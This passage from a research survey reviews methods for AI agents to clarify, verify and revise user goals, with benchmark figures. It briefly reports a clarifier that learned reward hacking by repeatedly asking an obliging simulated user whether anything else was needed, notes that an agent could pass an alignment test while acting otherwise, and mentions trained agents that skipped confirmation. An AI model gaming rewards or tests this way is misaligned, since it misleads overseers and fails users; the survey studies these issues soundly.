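Their proof sketch assumes that the agent will eventually have to ask about the impossible candidates, which is not always true. Suppose that the agent can take the tourist past the cathedral or the market, but no route passes both. She wants each of them with a probability of 0.9, and the impossible river crossing with a probability of 0.1. Asking about the river first takes 2.71 questions on average. Asking about the cathedral and then the market takes 2.09, because she usually wants both, in which case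 no route will satisfy her and the agent doesn't need to ask about the river.

The order among the impossible candidates also matters. A "yes" to any of them ends the questioning, so the agent should start with the one the user most probably wants. If she wants one of two impossible candidates with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, asking about the likelier one first takes 1.1 questions on average, and the reverse order takes 1.9. The theorem's main advice does hold if the agent can achieve together everything it can achieve separately. In that case it only needs to ask about the impossible candidates.

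The table compares the average number of questions asked by a robot using the method and by one that asks about every bottleneck, in small grid worlds with 20 possible user models.

| Environment | 16 states: planned / all | 36 states: planned / all | 64 states: planned / all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2.6 / 3.9 | 3.8 / 6.8 | 3.2 / 11.6 |
| Four Rooms | 2.0 / 3.7 | 3.2 / 3.7 | 3.2 / 3.2 |
| Puddle | 3.3 / 4.8 | 4.3 / 7.7 | 3.2 / 11.6 |
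| Rocks | 2.5 / 4.8 | 4.1 / 6.9 | 3.2 / 11.6 |

Planning the questions reduced their number most in the largest maze and not at all in the largest version of Four Rooms. Some of the paper's percentage reductions do not match these counts. For example, the paper gives a reduction of 0% for the smallest version of Four Rooms, although the count fell from 3.7 to 2.0.

The comparison may also overstate the method's advantage. On the largest grids, the robot that asks about everything needed exactly twice as many questions as there were bottlenecks in the users' models (11.6 for 5.8 in the maze, and 3.2 for 1.6 in Four Rooms), and the paper does not explain why. If one question per bottleneck were enough, the saving in the maze would be much smaller. Planning is slow too, and narrowing down the candidates on a grid of 64 squares took more than five minutes on a large server.

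### What if the answers are wrong?

In a user study, 54 people compared a robot that asked about every possible location or action with one that asked a single targeted question, and said which they would buy. Thirty-seven chose the robot that asked one question, significantly more than half (p = 0.009). The preference was clearer for a tour guide (20 of 28 people), where the exhaustive robot asked 22 questions, than for an office assistant (17 of 26, not significant on its own), where it asked five. The study did not include a robot that asked nothing, so it does not show whether people prefer one question to none.

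Tulli and colleagues assume that users answer correctly, which they consider reasonable for simple situations, but only 68.1% of their participants' answers matched the optimal way of doing the task. Some of the other answers may still have reflected what participants wanted, since someone who wanted to pass the port would count as mistaken if the best route avoided it. The mismatches were far from random. When asked about visiting a particular station, 85.7% of participants gave a non-optimal answer, and nearly everyone did when asked about loading coffee beans.

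The method chooses its questions from the places where the user's understanding of the task differs most from the robot's. Repeating a question would not help much, because a person with a false belief is likely to give the same answer.

In the coffee example, if the user's answer is right 68.1% of the time, whichever way she feels about the rug, the expected return after asking drops from 0.764 to 0.701. This reduces the value of the question from 0.089 to 0.026. If her answers were right less than about 55% of the time, a robot that followed them would do worse than one that never asked.

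If a robot has an error rate for the answers, it can treat each one as evidence and adjust its probabilities. The planned questioning cannot do this, so one mistaken "no" permanently removes a subgoal from the list, and one mistaken "yes" to an impossible candidate makes the agent abandon a task it could have done.

### Calculating the value with a language model

A tourist on a small map can want only a few things, but an ordinary request to a language model can be incomplete in countless ways. Dong and colleagues limit the possibilities by giving the agent a fixed set of possible goals and letting it ask only multiple-choice or yes-no questions. The language model estimates how likely each goal is, generates the user's possible answers, and re-estimates the probabilities for each answer. The program then applies the rule from the coffee example, and none of these steps requires training.

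In one test, the agent had to guess one of 100 animals, which earned 1 point, or one of 15 diseases, which earned 10. The researchers compared it with agents that asked a fixed number of questions or asked until they were confident enough, and chose the best of these for each cost after seeing the results. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the scores were as follows:

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its score | Score of the value rule |
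|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

The rule did best when the penalty for asking was low. At the highest penalty, it did worse than never asking. That should not happen on average if the agent's estimates are right, because the agent can always decline to ask, so the language model must have overestimated the value of its questions. Dong and colleagues did find that the model's probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

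The rule can also make an agent ask too little, because it looks only one question ahead. If all 100 animals are equally likely, a yes-no question raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%, so it is worth 0.01 point. If each question deducts 0.05 point, the agent would not ask it, although seven well-chosen questions would identify the animal for a total deduction of 0.35. The recursion for the tourist avoids this mistake by planning the whole series of questions, but it requires far more computation.

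Dong and colleagues assume the same penalty for every question, and they acknowledge that nobody has a good model of how much effort a question takes.

### Training a model to ask

Other researchers use reinforcement learning to train the language model to ask good questions. In three recent studies, the reward for a question is some measure of how much it reveals about a goal that the researchers know but the agent doesn't.

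*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* uses the simplest reward. It starts with detailed descriptions of photographs, removes between 1 and 15 details from each, and turns the rest into an ordinary request for a picture. The assistant can question a simulated user who has the full description. The assistant then writes its own description, and its reward is the share of the missing details that its description includes.

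When the assistant could ask one question per missing detail, it recovered 27.7% of the missing details before training and 78.2% afterwards. When it could not ask questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so it had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better. Its questions also became 22 to 37 words longer, and the answers grew longer too, so some of the improvement may come from asking for more in each question.

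Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train a small separate model, the clarifier, that can put a question to the user after each step the main agent takes. They write the user's true goal out as a text and measure how probable the clarifier finds that text before and after the exchange:

reward = (1/L) × [log P(goal after question and answer) − log P(goal before)]

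L is the length of the text. Not asking leaves the probability unchanged and earns 0, so a useless question can be worse than no question. In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of trainers. Asking her to confirm the size and colour she has already given earns −0.05. Asking how she wants to pay, which reveals her gift card number, earns 0.65.

This reward measures the amount of information, not its value to the task. A gift card number is long and impossible to guess, so revealing it can greatly raise the probability of the text. A preference that matters more to the customer may take only a word or two and change the reward much less.

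Deng and colleagues tested the clarifier on τ-Bench, where agents serve the simulated customers of a shop and an airline. They trained it only on shop tasks. It raised the share of tasks completed from 23.6% to 27.3%, averaged over five main agents, with 1.2 questions per task and only 0.3 extra steps in total. When they raised the maximum number of questions, success first rose and then fell, probably because the extra conversation distracted the agent.

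The gain is small partly because missing information was not the agents' main problem. One agent completed 15.4% of the tasks without the clarifier, 17.8% with it, and 18.0% when the customer explained everything in the first message. The clarifier's questions thus made up for nearly all of the loss from vague requests, but the agent still failed more than four tasks in five.

The clarifier also sometimes asks too late, because it gets its turn only after the main agent has acted. In one case, a customer asked for a better seat for "up to $600" without saying whether this was the limit for the upgrade or the whole trip. The clarifier asked which she meant, but the agent had already bought the upgrade.

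*IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that may search the web for half an hour before delivering a report, so a misunderstanding wastes a lot of time. The researchers took 50 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, a collection of research assignments, and made two lists of hidden wishes for each. The first contains details they had removed from the assignment. The second contains matters of focus and perspective that appear in the criteria for grading the report but not in the assignment.

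The agent earns more reward the closer the wording of its question is to one of the hidden wishes it should be asking about at that point. It also earns a bonus for asking only one question at a time. The agent first learns from prepared conversations. A second stage adds conversations with a simulated user and penalties for repetitive or irrelevant questions.

On the other 50 tasks in the collection, the researchers shortened the assignments, and the agent's questions then raised the scores of four commercial research systems by 2.7 to 8.2 points out of 100. With the original, detailed assignments, the score rose by only 1.6 points, from 45.2 to 46.8, so most of the benefit came from restoring what the researchers had taken out.

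Even the smaller gain may be an overestimate, because the simulated user's wishes come partly from the grading criteria, so every helpful answer gives the research system a hint about how the judges will mark its report. This is less of a problem in a second benchmark, which uses the profiles of real people. Personalisation scores there rose by about 0.4 to 0.8 points out of 10.

The trained agent asks nine questions, a number Luo and colleagues chose because it produced better reports than three or twelve. They define their measures of success in two inconsistent ways, but the way the figures change with the number of questions suggests that about 36% of the questions matched a hidden wish and that the questions uncovered about 27% of the wishes. A real user would therefore answer five or six of the nine questions without revealing a hidden wish, and the study doesn't account for this wasted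 effort.

### Offering help unasked

An agent that listens in on a meeting or a lesson has a similar decision to make at every moment, because speaking up also interrupts the user. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PASK*, describe the aim as maximising

E[Σ γᵗ (value of the help − λ × cost of the interruption)]

where λ says how much the user dislikes unnecessary interruptions. At each turn of the conversation, their model either stays silent, offers a quick explanation, or looks up what it remembers about the user before it decides.

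The model first learned from 100,000 artificial examples, then trained by reinforcement learning on about 2,000 recorded sessions, many from real users. People who knew the situation corrected the list of moments when help was needed. In the reward, fixed rules check the timing and format, and another language model judges whether the help was suitable, plausible and necessary. The reward does not include the weight λ, so the assistant would be the same for users who hate interruptions and users who welcome them.

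The benchmark consists of 100 further sessions with 3,936 turns, of which 42% call for help.

| Model | Helped when needed | Stayed silent when not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.9% | 93.4% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.3% | 78.3% | 80.8% |
| Xie and colleagues' model before training | 28.8% | 88.9% | 58.9% |
| Xie and colleagues' model after training | 83.1% | 85.2% | 84.2% |

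Most of the untrained models were good at either helping or keeping quiet, but not both. The trained model has the best average score, which weights the two kinds of error equally. At its error rate, it would still make about five unnecessary interruptions in a 60-turn conversation, which lasts about half an hour. The sessions are recordings, so they can't show whether users would get annoyed and turn the assistant off.

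Xie and colleagues also asked 20 people in each of three settings to rate the whole system. Most ratings were around 3 or 4. Ratings were highest for learning and lowest for daily life, where some people gave the system a 1 or a 2.

### Users who always know the answer

The rewards for asking good questions all depend on knowing the user's goal, which real users seldom write down. The researchers therefore train their agents with simulated users who are given the goal. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tells its simulated user, "You know what you meant". The simulated user in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) has to answer in under 20 words, give only the one piece of information the agent asked for, and push back if the question is vague.

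The last instruction guards against a form of reward hacking. Deng and colleagues first trained their clarifier with an obliging simulated user, who revealed the next part of the goal in response to any general question. The clarifier learned to keep asking whether the user had anything else to add, which earned a high reward without identifying what was missing. They then switched to a stricter simulated user for training, who answers such questions with "No, that's all", but they still tested the clarifier with the obliging one.

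Real people differ from both. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on τ-Bench and found that the simulated users make the tasks easier, so agents seem more successful than they are. Simulated users also gave uniformly positive feedback, while people expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users were especially poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The 3.7-point gain on τ-Bench could therefore be larger or smaller with real customers.

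Training can even make an agent less likely to check with its user. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents for people who describe their needs incompletely, often those with the least technical experience. After training, the agents sometimes acted without asking for confirmation, which the researchers warn could harm the users they wanted to help. This study, too, used only simulated users.

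The study with the photographs provides the best evidence that such training can help real people without burdening them. In it, 76 people each tried to recreate six photographs by writing a request and answering up to 15 questions, and they could stop whenever they liked. With the trained assistant, the pictures matched the photographs significantly better, and people answered fewer questions and spent less time. But they had the photograph to look at, so, like the Minecraft players with their blueprint, they never had to decide what they wanted.

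In that study the user decided when the questions should stop, and there is good reason to leave that decision to her. When the assistant decided in simulated conversations, it tended to stop too soon and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the missing details. This is unsurprising, because in training it always had to ask a set number of questions and so never learned when to stop.

If the user may quit at any moment, the assistant should ask its most valuable questions first. The researchers tried to teach this by training a second assistant with simulated users who lost patience at unpredictable points. With impatient users, it recovered 65.9% of the missing details, while the assistant trained only with patient users recovered 69.1%.

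## How can a user and an agent find and settle a disagreement?

An agent asks only about things it is unsure of, so a robot that is certain its user doesn't mind the rug will never ask about it, however well it has learned to choose its questions. If she does mind, she has to discover the disagreement herself, ideally before the robot's first delivery. To settle it, either she changes what she believes about the task or the robot changes its objective.

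### A driving test for robots

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) compare checking a robot's alignment to giving a driving test. An examiner needs only a few situations that an unsuitable driver would get wrong, not full knowledge of what the learner wants. The researchers look for the smallest set of questions that would expose a misaligned robot in the same way. A robot counts as aligned if, from every state, its policy scores as well on the user's reward function as the best policy would. A looser definition lets it fall short by a chosen amount.

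The coffee robot shows the geometry behind the test. Suppose its reward consists of two numbers, a reward a for reaching the desk and a penalty p for being on the rug, and the user wants it to go round. With γ = 0.9, it does so if two conditions hold:

- Going round beats crossing: 0.656a > 0.81a − 0.9p, which means p > 0.171a.
- Going round beats standing still: 0.656a > 0, which means a > 0.

Every possible reward function is a point on a graph with a on one axis and p on the other. Each condition limits the points to one side of a straight line. The points that satisfy both conditions form a wedge, and every robot whose reward lies in the wedge goes round the rug. The user can therefore test a robot without knowing its exact penalty, by asking whether it prefers the long delivery to the short one and whether it prefers the long delivery to doing nothing. A robot with a reward of zero everywhere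 fails the test because it has no preference.

With more features, each pair of a best action and a worse action in the same state adds a condition

w · (Φ(best) − Φ(worse)) > 0

where w lists the robot's weights and Φ is the discounted amount of each feature that follows the action. Many of these conditions follow from others, and a linear program removes them. In a small grid world with a goal, land and water, only two questions remained. One checked that the robot would rather reach the goal than wander about on land, and the other that it preferred land to water.

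The guarantee holds only if the robot answers and acts according to a single reward function built from features that the user shares. An agent whose answers and actions come from different processes could pass the test and still misbehave. If the user can only observe which action the robot takes in a given state, no test can be conclusive, because the robot might act differently next time.

Brown and colleagues also prove that two tests can cover an unlimited number of environments that share the same states and reward. But the tester must be able to build any environment and see the robot's entire policy in it, which no household could do.

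Most end-users also couldn't write down the reward function needed to compute the test, so the researchers had a program learn it from choices between pairs of drives in a driving simulator and turn it into a test. With a simulated user, the best tests classified every candidate correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 original comparisons. In a first pilot with real people's choices, accuracy was 72%, which is too low for a user to rely on a passing result.

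### Comparing two rankings

A test of this kind gives a verdict. Someone who is still adjusting a reward function would also like to know how far off it is. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks a set of recorded behaviours, the reward function ranks the same set by return, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

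(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In their example, a reward function gives a car 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A drive with a 10% chance of crashing has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The reward function matches their preferences on the other five of the six pairs of outcomes, so its alignment score, the number of matching pairs minus mismatched pairs divided by the total, is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Despite this fairly high score, if the risky drive is the best the car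 can manage, the reward function will lead it to drive when most people would want it to stay parked.

Potential-based hints and rescaling don't affect the score, as long as the behaviours in each pair start from the same situation.

The coefficient covers only the behaviours that somebody has ranked. Suppose the user who doesn't mind the rug adds a bonus of 0.3 for picking up the cup. She and her reward both rank the short delivery above the long one and standing still last, so the score is a perfect 1. If the set also includes picking the cup up and putting it down forever, which her reward ranks first and she ranks last, the score falls to 0. Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting varied behaviours from agents partly trained on different reward functions, which would probably include some loops. In the grid world with food and water, scores from 12 behaviours closely matched those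 from 1,200.

The researchers tested the score on 11 practitioners in the same grid world where many of Booth and colleagues' experts had gone wrong. Participants saw an expert's ranking and chose between two reward functions. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. A plot of the two rankings raised this to 95%. However, the researchers had generated the "expert" ranking from the task's own measure of success, so the score nearly revealed which reward function was better.

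A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), gave another 11 practitioners a more realistic task, setting the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of clips and chosen the better landing in each. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the score, and 20% if not. The group that did not see the score had only five members, and the reported spread means that one succeeded almost completely while the other four failed. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042) but could easily be much smaller in a larger group.

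The second group could see the return of every clip, so they could have counted the disagreements themselves. Providing the count still seems to have helped, and it reduced the reported mental workload by 30%. It did not save much work, since people adjusted the weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it.

The researchers then had a program learn the reward by maximising a smoothed version of the coefficient. This approach did at least as well as the usual Bradley–Terry method on three standard tasks, and in a racing game it produced more distinct driving styles. But once the coefficient has been used as the training target, it is no longer an independent check, so the user would need new comparisons to test the result.

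All of this was built for practitioners who have to interpret someone else's wishes. An end-user would rank the clips herself, which suits her better than choosing weights.

### Asking for reasons

Some disagreements don't show up in any recorded behaviour. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, gives the example of a car that learns from drives in which dogs always cross the road with their owners. The car may have learned to stop for people, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. All four rules fit the recordings equally well, and more recordings from the same streets won't distinguish them. The user may not discover the disagreement until the car meets a dog crossing alone.

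Their remedy is to have a tester ask the car about a familiar scene, such as a person crossing with a dog. The car gives the reward it assigns to the scene and the weight of each feature in that reward. If the weight on "dog" is low, the tester learns that the car may not stop for a dog on its own, even though no recording shows a dog alone. If she rejects the explanation, the car offers another, based on a different reward function that also fits the data, and she picks the better of the two. The car then updates its probabilities and the process repeats. Unlike Brown's test, which can only detect a wrong reward, this procedure also corrects it.

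In theory, each choice between two random explanations halves the set of possible reward functions, so seven choices would eliminate 99% of them. The experiments needed about 64 choices for simple rewards and 256 for those represented by a neural network. The table shows the average reward in three test environments, with simulated testers choosing between explanations.

| Environment | Without explanations | Signed weights | Unsigned weights | Best possible |
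|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stopping for dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Avoiding lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |

The form of the explanation mattered a great deal. Saliency maps, a common technique, show how much a feature counts but not whether it counts for or against. With dogs, the car did far worse when it and the tester agreed on such explanations than when it had none, because they had agreed only that dogs were important.

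The work described here doesn't show that end-users can judge a list of weights. The tester has to recognise that a low weight on "dog" is a fault, even if she hasn't thought of the stray dog in advance.

### Correcting the user's beliefs

The agent's plan may also be right, and the user may object only because she is missing a fact, as in Chakraborti and colleagues' example of a robot that tucks in its arm before driving. It is hard to pick out the facts that matter when the user's and the agent's models differ in hundreds of ways.

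Chakraborti and colleagues call this the model reconciliation problem. Their program starts from the user's task model and replaces one fact at a time with the agent's version, looking for the smallest set of replacements that makes the agent's plan the best one in her model too. These replacements are the explanation, and each must match the agent's own model, so the agent can't persuade her with facts it believes to be false.

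The tourist on her way to the art museum can serve as an example. The agent proposes the metro, which takes 15 minutes. Her model differs from the agent's in five respects:

- She doesn't know that there is a metro.
- She thinks the bridges are open, so that a bus would take 10 minutes. They are closed, and the bus isn't running.
- She thinks the ferry, which needs 12 minutes, doesn't run today. It does.
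- She thinks the ferry can stop at the museum. That landing stage is closed.
- She thinks the museum café is open. It isn't.

The only other route she knows is a 30-minute walk. The agent could explain itself in four ways:

| Explanation | What the agent tells her | Her conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the plan's own steps | the metro | The bus is faster |
| Smallest complete explanation | the metro, the bridges | The metro is best, until she hears that the ferry is running |
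| Smallest lasting explanation | the metro, the bridges, the landing stage | The metro is best, whatever else she learns |
| Every difference | all five facts | The metro is best |

Two facts are enough to convince the user now. But if she then sees a ferry leave, she will think the agent has overlooked a faster route. Mentioning the closed landing stage prevents this, but it also means telling her about a problem with a boat she didn't think was running. The shorter explanation is probably better for a single trip, and the longer one for an agent she uses every day.

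The method assumes that the agent knows the user's model and that the user plans as well as the agent does. It would give no explanation to a user who knew every relevant fact but had not worked out what followed from them. There can also be more than one smallest set. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*, a 2020 survey, reports that people attach different value to explanations that are equivalent in theory.

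People seem to explain plans in roughly this way when asked to be brief. In a later study, Chakraborti and colleagues had students play a rescue robot and explain 12 routes to a teammate with an outdated map by marking corrections on it. The 12 students who only had to show that each route was correct and optimal usually marked every difference between the maps. The 10 who also had to use as little information as possible usually gave the smallest complete explanation. The students were more certain that the corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added notes in their own words.

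The tourist's case also shows a more serious limit of model reconciliation. She wanted to see the city centre, and the metro runs beneath it. In the formal definition, the goal is part of the model, and every change moves her model towards the agent's. If she expects the route to include the centre, the method treats this as an error about the goal, which the agent corrects by telling her that it is only trying to reach the museum. This explanation is true and may prompt her to object, but it gives her no reason to accept the route. Model reconciliation settles disagreements about the world, but the agent has to change when the disagreement is about what the user wants.

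The agent can give way by choosing a plan close to what she expects, here the 30-minute walk, which leaves it little to explain. Chakraborti and colleagues describe agents that weigh how much worse such a plan is against the effort of giving an explanation.

### Helping people say what they value

To change the objective, the user must be able to say what is wrong with it. This is hard when the objective involves something like respect, which nearly everyone wants from a household robot but few could define. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) presents a chat system that helps each user work out a definition and turns it into a reward model for that user alone.

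They tested it with 21 people and a small grid of four orchards, each with its own owner. One agent moves about collecting apples and rubbish, and the participant has to decide whether it behaves respectfully. The dialogue goes through these steps:

1. The system picks a few recordings that differ as much as possible, and the participant explains in one to three sentences whether the agent was respectful in each.
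2. A language model guesses which criteria the participant is using and suggests others, such as whether the agent helps to pick up rubbish.
3. The participant accepts or rejects the suggestions, and can go back and explain the recordings again.
4. The system finds a recording it is unsure how to judge and asks about that one.

The language model then uses the whole conversation to score new recordings, giving a reward of 1 for respectful behaviour and 0 otherwise. Unlike a Markov reward, this reward is based on a complete recording, so it can depend on the order of the agent's actions. Some participants, for example, wanted the agent to pick up rubbish before it took any apples.

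Participants used 12 different criteria in total. One person cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, three people used seven criteria each, and only one pair of participants used the same set. In interviews, several said that their definition had changed along the way, sometimes because of the system's suggestions. The dialogue may have helped them discover what they valued, or it may have given them ideas they didn't have before, and the study can't show which.

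In a second study, nine people said what a self-driving car should do when every option would kill someone. In both studies, participants labelled 50 more cases, 30 to train ordinary neural networks for comparison and 20 to test all the models. The scores for respect are balanced so that random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Respect | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 68% | 65% |
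| Only the explanations from step 1 | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on the person's own 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The full dialogue did better than the shorter version in both studies, and Blair and colleagues attribute this to reflection. But the full version also included the answers about uncertain cases from step 4, so the improvement can't be attributed to reflection alone.

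Individual models were better than pooled ones for respect, where people agreed less. For the car, the two were about equal when the networks used a list of features, but the pooled model led by 77% to 67% when they used pictures. Pooling therefore helps when people largely agree and the task is hard to learn from a few examples. However, the pooled model's failure for respect is weaker evidence than it seems, because everyone labelled the same cases, so its 630 labels covered at most 50 situations.

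The dialogue needed only a handful of recordings, but in the study with the car it took 18 minutes on average, while labelling all 50 cases took 12. A network trained on just 30 of those labels did considerably better than the dialogue. Participants may have labelled quickly because the dialogue had already made them think. Still, collecting labels looks like the better choice for a value that people can apply without much thought.

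Blair and colleagues did not train an agent on any of these reward models. A model that is wrong about a third of the time would give an agent many chances for reward hacking, so a user would still have to watch how the agent behaved.

### Revising the objective after watching

*Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) makes such watching part of the method. It covers robots that explore and learn skills without an assigned task, and that may spend their time on things nobody needs. The user gives the robot a purpose, such as having fruit sorted into containers. The robot stores this as a "desire" that isn't tied to any particular place. In each new kitchen it works out a concrete goal, perhaps apples in the bowl and pears on the plate. Purpose and desire are aligned if they correspond to the same states of the world, even though the user and the robot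 perceive those states differently.

They illustrate this with an imaginary robot that shares its surroundings with people and battery chargers. The robot first runs eight trials without a purpose. The user then tells it to visit people during the day, which earns it a reward of 1 each time. Over the next four trials, she sees it visit people at night too, when they are asleep, because nothing discourages it. She adds a penalty of 10 for night visits and a reward of up to 1 for recharging at night. If the robot then visits someone at night and recharges, it scores −10 + 1 = −9.

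This approach suits people like Goyal and colleagues' camera owners, who couldn't imagine in advance what their agent might run into. The user only has to notice the night visits once they happen. But the robot has to wake somebody before the user can correct it, and while that is tolerable for a night visit, it would not be for an accident. The user is also designing a reward by trial and error, the method that misled Booth and colleagues' experts. The scenario can't show how well the approach would work, because nobody ran it. In the last four trials, the imaginary robot repeats its earlier behaviour to illustrate the new scores.

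### Proposals and concessions

Most of these methods are not negotiations in the strict sense, where both sides make proposals and give something up. The user learns about the agent from verification tests and the alignment coefficient, and about the world from model reconciliation. Revising a purpose is a one-sided change of instructions. Mahmud's car and Blair's chat system do propose alternative explanations and criteria, but they give nothing up when the user rejects one.

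Chakraborti and colleagues mention that a user who receives an explanation may "negotiate in course of further dialog", for example to change the agent's model, but their method changes only the user's model. It answers the question "Why this plan?", and *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on the approach, begins with the same question. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) comes closer to bargaining because it lets the user ask why the agent didn't do something else. The question becomes a constraint on the planning problem, and the agent has to plan again.

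Suppose the tourist asks, "Why not go through the centre?" With that constraint, the best route is the 30-minute walk. She may decide that this is too long and withdraw the demand, or ask whether she could leave the metro early and walk only the last part, which takes 20 minutes. Each question works as a counter-proposal, and the second leads to a route that neither had suggested at the start. The tourist is still the only one who has made a concession, because the agent counts the extra minutes on the assumption that they matter to her.

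An agent may have grounds to resist a user's request when it also answers to somebody else. In Baldassarre and colleagues' framework, the designer can build in needs that the user did not ask for, such as keeping the battery charged or not hurting people. A user who wants the robot to finish tidying before it recharges is then disagreeing with the designer. The framework allows two ways of ranking such desires. In a strict order, the robot attends to a lower desire only once it has satisfied the higher ones, and the user can't negotiate. Adjustable weights let the user negotiate, but a large enough reward for tidying could then also outweigh the need to avoid hurting people. Baldassarre and colleagues therefore give safety as their example of a need that belongs in a strict order, but a designer could safely leave the timing of a recharge negotiable.

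## What if the user's goal changes, or the agent changes it?

An agreement with an agent lasts only as long as the user wants what she agreed to. The tourist on her way to the art museum may decide that she would rather have lunch first. The agent has to give up the old goal, along with every plan it made for reaching it. The problem is harder if she changed her mind because of something the agent did. If an agent can influence what its user wants, changing her goal may be easier than doing what she asked.

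### Keeping up with a user who changes her mind

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies intent drift, in which parts of a request that the user has withdrawn or replaced still affect what the agent does. The researchers took tasks with checkable answers, including programming, maths, database queries, summaries and calls to software tools, and turned them into conversations. A simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements until they match the original task, so the original check can still grade the result. For example, the simulated user might switch the programming language or set a limit and later drop it. The researchers included a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade. At the end, the simulated user asks for the answer without repeating the current requirements.

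Gemini 3.5 Flash attempted 627 tasks at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, conversations averaged about one replaced value and 0.6 withdrawn requirements, and the mean score was 0.476 out of 1. At the hardest level, they averaged 2.2 replaced values and 2.5 withdrawn requirements, and the mean score was 0.384. The score fell most on one set of programming problems, from 0.582 to 0.273, but rose slightly on calling software tools.

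The hardest conversations were also nearly three times as long as the easiest ones, but length alone seems to matter little. On a smaller set of 125 tasks, the score was 0.778 when the user gave the whole task in one message, and 0.734 when she gave it in her first message and then only confirmed it for many turns. In conversations of the same length in which she changed her mind, the score was 0.469. The eight models that Zhang and colleagues tried on these tasks got 58–64% of them completely right from a single message, but only 18–26% in the hardest conversations.

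The researchers then gave one model, Qwen3.5-122B, various kinds of help with conversations of medium difficulty:

| What the model received | Mean score |
|---|---|
| The whole task in one message | 0.778 |
| The conversation | 0.367 |
| The conversation, with older parts summarised | 0.354 |
| The conversation and a list of current requirements, kept by another model | 0.467 |
| The conversation and the correct list | 0.549 |

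Even with a correct list of what the user wanted, the model recovered just 44% of the loss, so working out her current wishes is only part of the problem. The old conversation also remained in the model's context, including any conclusions the model had drawn from requirements that no longer applied. StateForge, the method used in the fourth row, tries to remove such conclusions from its list, but the researchers could not show that it works better than simpler recaps that use as much computation.

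Some of the loss may not strictly be intent drift. Zhang and colleagues read the conversations and found that agents often did drop a requirement the user had withdrawn. When agents used software tools, a common mistake was putting the new value in the wrong place.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, separate three kinds of change. The user can reveal a new detail, revise an earlier one, or switch to a related task, such as from finding a restaurant to booking a table there. The full test contains two changes of each kind. The researchers ran it with nine models, and GPT 5.5 got these percentages of tasks right:

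| Changes in the conversation | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Two new details | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Two switches | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All six | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Tack and colleagues say that switching tasks is consistently the hardest kind of change, which is true for maths and database queries but not for web search, where GPT 5.5's score fell far more when details arrived gradually. The software results come from only 50 tasks, so a difference of four points is two tasks. Three models, including GPT 5.1, scored zero on software once the user's wishes changed. GPT 5.1 had used up its 100 tool calls per turn, mostly looking through files, so its zero does not show that it misunderstood the user.

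To find out whether models lose track of the user's wishes or fail to act on them, the researchers asked GPT 5.1 after each turn of the maths conversations what the user currently wanted. It was right 96% of the time with two revisions and 82% with two switches. They also gave GPT 5.5 the correct current request at every turn. With two switches, this raised its score on database queries from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the request did not change. Both studies find that knowing the current request helps but is not enough.

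A user can provide this help herself by restating her whole request before the agent acts. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents handled simulated deliveries, shops and travel bookings. When the simulated user changed her mind, the partial-credit score fell by 0.103, but restating the full request at the end removed the loss. In both benchmarks, however, the simulated user always ends up with a definite task that has a known answer. A real user who keeps changing her mind may not be able to say what she now wants.

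### Goals that never come up

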